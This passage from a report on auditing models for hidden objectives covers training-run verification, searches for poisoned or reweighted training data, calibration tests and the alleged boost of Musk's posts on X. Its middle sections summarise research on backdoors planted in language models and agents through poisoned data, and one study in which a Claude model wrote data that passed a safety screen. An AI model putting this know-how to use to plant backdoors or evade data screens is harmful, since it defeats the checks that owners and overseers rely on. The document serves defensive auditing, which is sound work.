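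Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn instead rewrote the basic operations so that they give identical results on CPUs and on GPUs from NVIDIA and Apple. Anyone can replay a step of the OPEN-1B run on a single ordinary machine. The rewritten operations took roughly five times as much computing time as standard software on six machines, and 6.8 times as much on one. The whole run took almost 28 days on 48 GPUs, and would take more than three and a half years on one GPU of the same kind. Gensyn therefore hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

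*Verde* (2025), an earlier paper on the same library, reported an overhead of under 30%, but only for large matrix multiplications on their own. It proposes that several providers train the same model and a referee settles any disagreement. This takes at least twice as much computation as training once and works if at least one provider is honest.

### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof lets the trainer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the model. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step takes, even though the step trains only a small add-on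 to the model. Proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives a faster time of 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list no model size for it, so the figures are hard to compare. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. Researchers have had working proofs for logistic regression since 2023, but a lender with a model that small can retrain it instead.

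In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that data. This avoids the computation needed to prove every training step. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training had lasted. The auditor can also request the difference in loss between two groups, which could expose a tilt. But the proof covers only what the auditor thinks to request, and a model with a hidden objective can still have a low overall loss.

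Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. The chip isolates the training software from the computer's owner and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software it loaded. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers, and 24% with 8-bit numbers. They work for Confidential.ai and did not measure security.

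For older GPUs without this protection, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that a protected processor keep the model and recompute a random sample of the GPU's work. Either way, the owner has to trust the chip maker. Srivastava and colleagues warn that anyone who extracts the signing key from even one GPU can defeat the scheme.

| Method | Added cost | What a pass establishes | What the owner has to trust |
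|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled replay with a tolerance (Su and colleagues) | 14.3% when auditing 5% | The sampled intervals followed the declared procedure closely | Most of the auditors, and whoever set the limits |
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | About 5 times the normal training time, plus the replay | The replayed steps match exactly | The special library, and that enough people check |
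| Several providers (*Verde*) | At least one more full run | The providers agree, or the referee has found the faulty one | At least one provider, and the referee |
| Proof of each step (Xia and colleagues) | About 1,000 times the step | Every step followed the declared procedure | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| Proof of the final loss (Liang and colleagues) | About 1 to 2 minutes for the main calculations | The model has the stated loss on the auditor's data | The cryptography, and the auditor's choice of data |
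| Trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | 10% to 24% | The attested software ran | The chip maker, and the secrecy of its keys |

Only replay and the proof of the final loss can still be used on a suspect run that has finished. The other methods have to be in place before training starts.

### When the recorded procedure is itself wrong

Replay checks whether the provider followed the recorded procedure, so a bad weight already written into that procedure will pass. Suppose the fee collector drafts the lender's task and includes the late-fee term in the loss function with a weight of 2. An honest provider trains the model as instructed. The auditors run the same loss function, get the same gradients apart from rounding, and pass every interval. Exact replay, a proof of each step or trusted hardware would make it more certain that the provider followed the procedure, but would also miss the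 bad weight. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases, though an auditor can look for them in the published recipe and data.

The remedy is to replay the run with different loss code, written from the lender's own declaration by someone who has not seen the training code. This immediately exposes the hidden term. For log loss, the gradient with respect to a borrower's log-odds is the predicted chance of default minus the outcome, where 1 means default and 0 means repayment. For B, the declared objective gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and because training moves against the gradient, it raises B's score. The collector's term adds 2 × (0.6 − 0) = 1.2, bringing the total to +0.8, so training lowers B's score instead. The difference is too large to be a rounding error.

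The auditors should also get their libraries from a separate source. If a tampered package computed the loss in the original run and the auditors install the same package, the two runs will match despite the tampering.

Independent loss code still reads the same training table. If somebody changed B's outcome in that table from "defaulted" to "repaid", training on the declared objective would lower B's score, and a replay would match the original run exactly. To find the change, the investigator has to compare the table with the records it came from.

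## Searching the training data and its weights

A replay can miss false outcomes and planted weights in the training table, so the investigator also has to search the data. For a lender, much of this work resembles an ordinary financial audit, and the harder methods are useful mainly when there is too much data to check by hand.

### The weight column

If the table has a column of sample weights, the investigator should first find out who filled it in and by what rule. Legitimate weights usually follow a formula, such as one divided by a loan's chance of entering the sample. The investigator can recompute the column from that formula and list the rows that differ. If no documented rule reproduces the column, the person whose account last wrote to it should explain it.

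The next step is to sort the records by weight and see how much of the total the heaviest ones carry. Suppose the table has 10,000 records, of which 100 have a weight of 50 and the rest a weight of 1. The total weight is 9,900 + 5,000 = 14,900, so 1% of the records carry 34% of it. The effective sample size turns this imbalance into a single number:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective size here is 14,900² / 259,900, or about 854. If the records are independent and equally variable, their weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 854 records. With equal weights, the effective size is the number of records.

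This number exposes large weights on a few records, but it can miss smaller changes that matter more:

| Change to a table of 10,000 records | Share of total weight on the changed records | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10,000 |
| 100 records get a weight of 50 | 34% | 854 |
| 100 records get a weight of 3 | 2.9% | 9,633 |
| 2,000 defaulters get an ordinary class weight of 4 | 50% | 6,400 |
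| 300 defaulters with earlier missed payments get a weight of 0.5 | 1.5% | 9,926 |
| 100 records appear 50 times each, all with a weight of 1 | 34% | 14,900 |

A legitimate class weight lowers the effective sample size far more than halving the weights of 300 defaulters does, but halving those weights made the lender approve 400 people it would otherwise have refused. An investigator can find this change by calculating the average weight for each combination of outcome and feature. Defaulters with earlier missed payments would average 0.5 and everybody else 1. The breakdown should include facts that the model doesn't use, such as late fees, because a hidden party can use them to choose which records to change.

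The last row shows how copying hides a weight. The effective size goes up because the formula counts every copy as a new loan. Adding up the weights of all rows with the same loan number before applying the formula brings the effective size back to 854.

### Re-checking labels against the evidence

The outcomes in the training data can be false even if every weight is one. To re-check a label, a reviewer uses evidence such as bank statements to decide whether the borrower defaulted, without seeing the label recorded in the training table.

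Checking a random sample of labels helps estimate how many are wrong. If 100 of 10,000 labels are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only ten are false, the chance falls to about 26%. So a random sample with no false labels is strong evidence against widespread relabelling, but not against a few targeted changes.

When the weights are unequal, the investigator should also sample records in proportion to their weight, much as financial auditors sample invoices in proportion to their value. If 100 of 10,000 records have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 1, a sample of 20 drawn this way would contain about seven of the heavily weighted records, while a plain random sample of 20 would probably contain none.

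A third sample should cover the records that a hidden party would have most reason to change. For the lender, these are the records of borrowers who paid late fees and any records edited after the loan closed. Tampering is more likely to turn up in this sample, but its error rate can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest of the table.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the re-check finds twelve wrong labels, and every one turns a default into a repayment for somebody who paid late fees. Carelessness would be a poor explanation, because careless mistakes would usually turn some repayments into defaults too. A system that records defaults several months late could still produce the pattern without any tampering, so the investigator should check the dates.

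### Comparing the table with upstream copies

If someone kept an earlier copy of the whole table, the investigator does not need to check a sample. They can run the documented cleaning steps on that copy, match the result to the training table by loan number, and list the added, removed and changed rows. The removed rows deserve as much attention as the others, because deleting a row has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

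The earlier copy must come from someone the hidden party could not influence. The collector's archive, for example, would match any false labels the collector had supplied. The lender's bank statements would be a better source. If loan B is labelled "repaid" but the statements show no payments on it after the fourth month, the label is wrong even if it matches the collector's archive.

### Tracing a bad prediction back to its records

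Sometimes an investigator starts with a prediction that looks wrong and has to find the records that produced it. The most direct test, called leave-one-out, is to delete one record, retrain the model, and see how the prediction changes. Repeating this for 10,000 records is feasible for a three-parameter regression but impractical for a large network.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Write ℓₑ for the loss the model would have on the suspect prediction if the suspicious outcome were the true one. The effect of slightly raising the weight of training record i is

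dℓₑ/dwᵢ = −∇ℓₑᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ and ∇ℓₑ are the gradients of the two losses, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained parameters. A large negative value means that record i pushed the model towards the suspicious outcome. Influence here is the effect of an objective weight, calculated for one record at a time. For the lender's regression, H is a table of nine numbers and the estimate is usually good. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) review earlier work and note that the estimate is typically poor for larger neural networks.

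A more basic problem with checking one record at a time is that it can miss the combined effect of duplicates. Suppose ten past loans look identical to a flexible model and three of them defaulted, so the score for such applicants is 30%. Someone then enters one of the repaid loans 50 times instead of once, and the score falls to 3/59, or 5.1%. Deleting one copy raises it only to 5.2%, so each copy looks harmless, but deleting all 50 raises it to 33%.

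Brophy and colleagues found a related weakness in boosted trees, and their focus on these models makes the study the most useful one here for many lenders. They compared eight methods on 22 real-world datasets, using four common tree libraries, including XGBoost. Leave-one-out reliably found the single most influential record but did badly at finding the most influential set, partly because removing even one record often changed the trees' structure. Methods that assumed a fixed structure did better. One of these, BoostIn, performed at least as well as existing methods and ran more than 10,000 times faster than the previous leading method for trees.

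A lender could use such a ranking to decide which labels to re-check first, but it should not assume that a low-ranked record has not been poisoned. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research on these methods rarely considers people who deliberately manipulate the scores.

### Searching for poison in groups

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, avoided the one-record problem by searching for groups. They assume the investigator has the model, the training software, all the training data and one prediction that an attacker caused. The method first estimates how the model's last layer would change if it had not learned from each record, then groups records with similar effects into two clusters. It then adjusts the model to forget one cluster at a time. If the model remains at least as confident in the wrong answer without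 a cluster, the method discards that cluster as harmless. It repeats the process on the remaining records until it can discard no more, which took at most four rounds in the attacks the researchers examined closely.

Across six kinds of attack on images and malware, at least 98.4% of the records that the group search flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. Ordinary influence functions scored less than 69% on both measures for a simple attack on CIFAR-10. On the larger ImageNet, they had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs, while the group search took two to three and a half hours. Shan and colleagues tried four ways to evade the search, and the most effective lowered its accuracy by less than four percentage points.

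Even a small error rate matters if the result leads to an accusation. In the CIFAR-10 test, 5,000 images were poisoned and 99.5% of the flagged images were among them, so about 25 clean images were wrongly flagged. A single flagged loan is therefore weak evidence against its supplier, though hundreds from the same supplier would be much stronger evidence.

The malware test most resembles the lender's problem because its data were a table of 600,000 programs, each described by 2,351 numbers. The search worked about as well there as on images, finding 98.2% of the poison with 99.2% precision. But the model was a neural network, and the method relies on gradients in the last layer, which boosted trees do not have.

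*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of search to federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their records. The 2024 version of the paper reports that the Shan method and a rival method based on influence did less well on ordinary, pooled data when the data were unbalanced. Loan data are usually unbalanced because most borrowers repay.

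The search also needs a prediction that is known to be wrong, so it suits a backdoor better than a tilt. If a hidden term lowers C's score from 30% to 19% and C repays, the prediction doesn't look suspicious. An investigator who suspects a tilt would do better to trace the average score of a whole group, such as applicants who later paid late fees, and find which records lower it.

### What has improved since 2022

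The largest gains have come in language models, where ordinary influence estimates were weakest. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared training examples using the model's internal state instead of its parameters. For each example, they recorded the state at the end of the prompt and the direction it would have to change to begin the given answer. They then ranked the examples by how similar these measurements were to those for a bad answer.

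Li and colleagues planted backdoors in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 250 training examples that their method ranked highest, more than 99% were poisoned in every model. For the older methods, the figure was between 4% and 8%. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar advance for images. Its method retrieved nearly all the relevant poisoned pictures when 1% of the training set carried a backdoor, while influence-based methods performed poorly.

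These successes do not extend to every backdoor. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes a harder test on the language model Qwen3-8B. Choosing records at random found 10.5% of the poison, and four versions of a gradient method found between 11% and 22%. The backdoor still worked about 80% of the time after retraining without the records these methods chose. Comparing internal states found 49% on average, but the results varied too much between runs for a single run to be reliable.

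*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly predicted what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data, so a high score is a reason to test a record. The test compares a model retrained without the suspect records to one retrained without an equal number of randomly chosen records. The lender can do this in seconds.

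### How little poison can be enough

Sampling has a chance of finding poison only if there is enough of it. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

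For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If they were of average length, a random check of 100,000 documents would have about a 15% chance of including at least one. When Souly and colleagues adapted existing models to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

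In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used in the first stage of training and kept all the later training data clean. The poisoned text was meant to make the finished agent issue an attacker's command whenever a request included a file path containing a certain company's name. The success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion.

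The 92.7% is easy to misread. For each request, the researchers drew 32 responses and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If a single response contains it with probability p, the chance that at least one of 32 does is

1 − (1 − p)³²

This reaches 92.7% when p is only about 8%. The average rate for single responses could be higher if some requests triggered the command much more often than others, but the headline figure alone does not establish that. Counting this way is reasonable for an attacker who gets many attempts and needs one to work, but it does not measure the risk in a single run.

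A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounted to roughly half a million documents, so the result doesn't show that 250 would have been enough. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the same rate gave 10.5% success across the main runs. Cutting the poison to 2,500 documents gave 1.4% in a single run, again counting any of 32 responses. Training a model to take a complicated action, and having that behavior survive further training, seems to require much more poison than getting it to produce gibberish.

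Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and the finished agents never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data is difficult because a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document. They consider checking an agent's commands before execution more practical.

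All these figures come from language models, and the near-constant number does not apply to a tilt in a table of loans. To lower the score of applicants like C from 30% to 19%, a hidden party would have to add about 58 repaid loans for every 100 genuine loans of that kind, or about 5,800 for 10,000. The number of added loans has to grow with the group because each genuine loan moves the score back towards 30%.

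A backdoor in a table is closer to the language-model case. If hardly any genuine applicants have the trigger, such as a particular employer code, a flexible model such as a random forest could learn the false pattern from very few rows, because there is little genuine data to outweigh them. The lender should therefore look closely at rare feature values whose records all have the same outcome, even if a value appears in only a handful of records.

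### Data that passes a screen

Companies that train language models often use another model to screen the data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, report that a Claude model, given enough attempts and access to such a screen, wrote data that passed it and still made a small research model misbehave. Anthropic uses a similar screen in production, alongside other defences. The test was deliberately one-sided, so it shows that harmful data can pass a screen, but not how often this happens in practice. A loan table contains no prose for such a screen to judge. The nearest equivalent is a check for impossible or unusual values, and a false but plausible "repaid" would pass that too.

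Even perfectly examining one batch of data can give the wrong answer, because the batch's effect depends on the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer in German, and every request included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without that instruction. A model trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when the request mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

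Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with the unusual behaviour, and it mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

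L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The variable q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, and a and c set how strongly training resists attributing the poisoned behavior to the task and the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L rises from 3% with no clean data to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers chose these values to show the shape of the effect, so the rough match with the 72% is not independent support for the theory.

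The effect also occurs outside language models. In the training data for a small network that reads handwritten digits, the researchers labelled 500 digits from 0 to 4 as "7" and marked each with a white patch. The network then misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other correctly labelled digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase did not come from having more data.

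The study did not test loan records, but the regression's logic applies to them. Suppose a supplier sends a batch of car loans that share an employer code and are all falsely marked as repaid. A model trained on this batch alone cannot tell whether the employer or the type of loan explains the repayments. Once the batch is combined with the lender's other car loans, some of which defaulted, only the employer code can explain them. To test a new batch, the lender should therefore train one model on its existing loans and another on those loans plus the batch, then compare the two models' scores for applicants who share the batch's unusual features.

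## Testing outputs for signs of a hidden objective

A regulator, a customer or the lender's own auditor may have only a list of past predictions and their outcomes, and no access to the training data or code. The list can show that scores are wrong, for which applicants, and since when. It rarely shows why, because several innocent causes produce errors similar to those from a hidden objective.

### Calibration, overall and by group

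A model has good calibration if its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that about 10% of applicants with a score of 10% default. The simplest test compares the number of defaults, O, with the number that the model predicted, which is the sum of the scores qᵢ:

z = (O − Σqᵢ) / √(Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

If every score is right and borrowers default independently, the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of defaults, and z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance about 5% of the time.

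This example reuses the 10,000 invented applicants, with the weight of defaulters who had missed earlier payments cut by half. It assumes for now that every applicant got a loan and that they defaulted at the true rates. The model predicts 1,139 defaults and 1,250 occur, so z is 3.7. Among the 1,000 applicants with earlier missed payments, it predicts 189 and 300 occur, so z is 9.5. The same 111 unpredicted defaults stand out far more in the smaller group because the other 9,000 applicants add only noise.

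The groups should depend on facts known at the time of application. Since the collector's hidden term concerns borrowers who pay late fees, the investigator can estimate each applicant's chance of paying them from the application, and test the model's predictions for applicants with a high chance. Testing the borrowers who went on to pay late fees would be misleading, because late fees are also a sign of financial trouble, and a model without the hidden term would underestimate defaults in that group too.

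### How many cases the test needs

Suppose applicants in a group truly default at a rate of p and the model gives them a score of q. A rough formula for the number of outcomes needed to detect the difference is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / (q − p)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the power, at 80%. With a true rate of 5%, a weight of 3 on defaulters raises the score to 13.6%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0475 / 0.0864², or about 50 cases. A weight of 1.2 raises the score only to 5.9%, and the formula then gives about 4,200 cases.

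These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the random variation at the true default rate. The z test uses the variation implied by the model's scores, which is larger when the scores are too high. Replacing the formula's numerator with (1.96√(q(1 − q)) + 0.84√(p(1 − p)))² corrects this.

| Weight on defaulters | Score when the true rate is 5% | Cases needed, rough formula | Cases needed, corrected formula |
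|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.6% | 50 | 98 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 182 | 281 |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 694 | 897 |
| 1.2 | 5.9% | 4,214 | 4,728 |

The correction matters most in small samples. Fifty loans with a true default rate of 5% produce only two or three defaults on average, so the normal approximation behind both formulas is poor. By exact calculation, the z test has a 54% chance of detecting a weight of 3 in 50 loans and a 77% chance in 100. I would plan on at least 100 loans.

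The collector's term lowers the score of applicants like C from 30% to 19%. Under the corrected formula, a lender needs about 110 outcomes from such applicants to detect the change. A few hundred outcomes can therefore be enough to find a tilt large enough to change many decisions, but loans take months or years to produce them.

### Testing many groups

An investigator who tests 26 separate groups at the 5% level has a 74% chance of flagging at least one even if the model has no hidden objective. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. With 26 groups, z must exceed 3.10 instead of 1.96, which roughly doubles the number of cases needed in each group.

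The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient than Bonferroni. The investigator sorts the groups by p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the scores are right, from smallest to largest. The investigator then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its position in the list times 5%, divided by the number of groups, and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method flags the first three groups, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

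The method limits the expected share of flags that are false, which suits a search whose flags will be checked further. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to find which groups a model treats differently. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to 26 simulated groups and looks for gaps above a set tolerance. A tolerance also makes sense for a lender, because no real model is perfectly calibrated, and with enough data every group would fail a test for a gap of exactly zero.

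Overlapping groups, such as applicants under 30 and applicants with low incomes, are harder to handle. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, to bound the gaps in all the groups at once, even when there are infinitely many groups. A simpler approach is to search for suspicious groups in one half of the outcomes and test only those groups on the other half.

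### Testing for a suspected beneficiary

A calibration test finds errors but doesn't measure who gains from them. An investigator who suspects a particular hidden target can test for it directly with a regression. This requires the features of past applicants as well as their scores, because the investigator has to train an independent model of the declared target, called a reference model.

Suppose again that the company that trains the model earns a commission when refused applicants take a dearer loan elsewhere. Write s for the suspect model's score, r for the reference model's score and h for the estimated chance that the applicant would take the dearer loan. A second target with objective weight λ moves each score a fixed fraction of the way from the declared target to the hidden one, so if the estimates are accurate,

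s − r = b(h − r), where b = λ / (1 + λ)

The investigator plots s − r against h − r for all applicants and fits a line. Its slope is b, and rearranging gives

λ = b / (1 − b)

In the earlier example, a λ of 0.1 raised an applicant's score from 10% to 16.4%, an increase of 6.4 points. The applicant's chance of taking the more expensive loan was 80%, so the gap between the targets is 70 points and the slope is 6.4/70, or 0.091. The formula then gives a λ of 0.091/0.909, or 0.1.

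This regression can produce a positive slope even when the suspect model has no second target, because r appears on both sides. Suppose the reference score for some applicant is five points too low. Both s − r and h − r are then five points too high. For an applicant whose reference score is too high, both are too low, so the plotted points slope upwards. If the true gaps between the targets have a standard deviation of 20 points and the reference model's errors have one of 5, the false slope is 5² / (20² + 5²), or 0.059, and the investigator would infer a λ of 0.06 when the true value is zero.

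Two reference models, r₁ and r₂, solve the problem if the investigator trains them on separate sets of records. Regressing s − r₁ on h − r₂ puts different errors on the two sides, and if those errors are unrelated, the false slope disappears on average. Errors in r₂ still pull a real slope slightly towards zero, in this example from 0.091 to 0.086. The following ratio of covariances removes that effect too, provided h is accurate:

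b = Cov(s − r₁, h − r₂) / Cov(h − r₁, h − r₂)

The records for r₂ should also be ones that the suspect model did not train on. Otherwise r₂ and the suspect model can share errors, which would hide a real slope. The two reference models can make the same mistake even when trained on separate records. For example, two logistic regressions that assume risk rises steadily with missed payments will both be wrong if risk levels off after the third missed payment, so one reference should be a different kind of model. Both also need trustworthy labels, because if they were trained on falsified outcomes, their predictions would agree with the suspect model's.

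The right regression depends on the form of the hidden term. The collector's late-fee term gives a score of s = r / (1 + λf), where f is the share of similar applicants who pay late fees. Then r − s equals λ × s × f, so the investigator would regress r − s on s × f, and the slope would be λ. For applicants like C, r − s is 0.11 and s × f is 0.055, which gives a λ of 2. Errors in the reference model cause less trouble here because r appears on only one side of the regression.

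### Paired cases

An investigator who can submit test applications can test the model more directly than with a regression, by submitting a pair that differs only in who benefits. Suppose a lender receives its applications from brokers, and one broker is suspected of having influenced the model. The investigator submits the same application twice, changing only the broker's code. If the scores differ, the code affects the prediction.

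The difference may be legitimate, since a careful broker's customers may default less often. Submitting the same pair to the reference model shows how large an effect the declared objective justifies. One pair is enough to measure the effect in a logistic regression, because the code shifts every applicant's log-odds by the same amount. A tree model may respond to the code only for some applicants, so the pairs should cover a range of incomes and credit histories.

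Paired cases cannot test for the collector's scheme, because the lender's application form has no field for future late fees. And they reveal a backdoor only if the investigator happens to change the feature that triggers it.

Researchers have used a paired design on social media, where outputs vary so much that one pair is not enough to show a difference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the top posts from the feed ranked by Twitter's algorithm and, as a reference, the latest posts from the accounts the user followed. They tested each difference with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two feeds within each pair many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large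 as the real one. They tested 26 outcomes, and every result significant at the 5% level survived a correction that limited false discoveries to 1%.

### Sudden changes over time

Tampering starts on a particular day, so the date of a sudden change in a model's errors can narrow down which release, setting or edit to examine. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a common method for detecting such a change. Each month, the investigator calculates z for that month's loans, subtracts a small allowance such as 0.5, and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. Because random errors mostly cancel out, a steadily rising total suggests a persistent error.

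Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a month with an average score of 5%. The standard deviation of monthly defaults is then about seven. If defaults begin to exceed predictions by ten a month, the total grows by almost one a month and crosses an alarm level of 5 in about six months. A second total with the signs reversed detects scores that have become too high.

A quicker check, which needs no outcomes, is for the lender to score a fixed set of test applications every day. Because the applications never change, a change in their scores means that somebody changed the model or the software around it. Release records should explain every such change. This check will not find tampering that began before the first day of scoring.

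### The case of Elon Musk's posts on X

The best-known public allegation of a sudden change in a ranking system concerns X, which orders posts largely by predicting how users will respond to them. The alleged hidden party is the company's owner, Elon Musk, rather than an outsider. X's users would not have known about any change he ordered.

Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, published in February 2023, relied on interviews and internal documents. A post by Musk during the Super Bowl had drawn about 9.1 million views, while one by President Biden had drawn nearly 29 million. Platformer reported that Musk demanded an explanation, that his deputies threatened to fire the engineers, and that about 80 people worked on the problem. By the next afternoon, according to the report, new code boosted Musk's posts in the ranking by a factor of 1,000 and exempted them from rules that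 stop one account from flooding the feed. The company later lowered the factor. As described, the boost changed the ranking without retraining, so it resembles a changed threshold more than a changed objective weight.

*Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee who had accepted a job at Google. Musk said that six months of likes and views showed no boost, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. The reporters stood by their story. Data from other busy accounts could help distinguish the two explanations, because a general bug should also have raised their replies, while a multiplier for one account would have raised only Musk's.

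View counts alone were inconclusive because they varied so widely. According to Platformer, views of Musk's individual posts that month ranged from under 8 million to 118 million.

Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting users' chronological and algorithmic feeds that fortnight, and these are better evidence. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the data for 376 users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk's posts reached 94 of these users in the chronological feed and 179 in the algorithmic one, an increase of 85. The next largest increase for any account was 39 users, and Biden's official account fell from 74 to 68.

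These counts are consistent with Platformer's report but do not confirm it. They are totals for the whole collection period, so they cannot show a jump on a particular day. An algorithm designed only to predict engagement would also favour some popular accounts over others. The ranking code Twitter published that March contained a marker for posts by Musk, though Efstratiou and colleagues think it was probably there for testing and monitoring.

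Their study also shows how a test can identify the wrong beneficiary. Right-leaning accounts gained more from the algorithm than left-leaning ones, but they also posted more content that stirred up conflict, and Musk replied to them or reposted them more often. Once the researchers controlled for these and other characteristics, the advantage disappeared. They caution that their results may not be causal, because users were not randomly assigned to feeds.

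### The break of July 2024

Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for a change in engagement with prominent accounts on X between January and October 2024. They applied CUSUM to Musk's figures and found a break around 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in comparison accounts from the change in the account of interest. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that this method showed Musk gaining about 6.4 million views per post beyond the general rise. The last column below shows how much more Musk's figures grew than those of the other accounts.

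| Measure | Change for Musk | Change for comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% more |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% more |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% more |

Musk's relative gain was largest in views. If a platform shows posts to people who are less interested in them, views should grow faster than likes. The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a news event that made many people look at Musk's account without approving of it.

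A gunman tried to assassinate Trump on 13 July, and Musk endorsed Trump within hours. Difference-in-differences assumes that Musk's account would otherwise have changed in step with the others, which is doubtful on a day when Musk was in the news. *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, notes that the paper never mentions the shooting. It also criticises the comparison between Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning accounts, because the Democrats were politicians and the Republicans were mostly commentators.

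That comparison of ten accounts gave weaker results. Republican-leaning accounts already had more views before July and gained more afterwards, but there was no significant partisan difference in retweets. X also restricted access, so the researchers could not be sure they had collected every post.

Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody outside the company can know for sure whether X changed its algorithm. The Conversation, which published their summary, asked X for comment and received no reply before its deadline. X had published its ranking code, but Pixel Envy found no public update since July 2023, so the published version could not show any change made a year later. I think the study is good evidence that attention changed suddenly, but weak evidence of tampering. A chronological feed for the same users, like the one from 2023, would have helped to distinguish the two.

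X did respond to a separate allegation in France, where a member of parliament accused it of manipulating its algorithm for foreign interference. The company called this "completely false" (Dawn, *X says it won't cooperate with politically motivated French probe*, 2025). In May 2026 the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into alleged abuse of algorithms and other matters (Report, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). Opening a judicial investigation puts investigating judges in charge but does not establish wrongdoing.

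### Changed base rates

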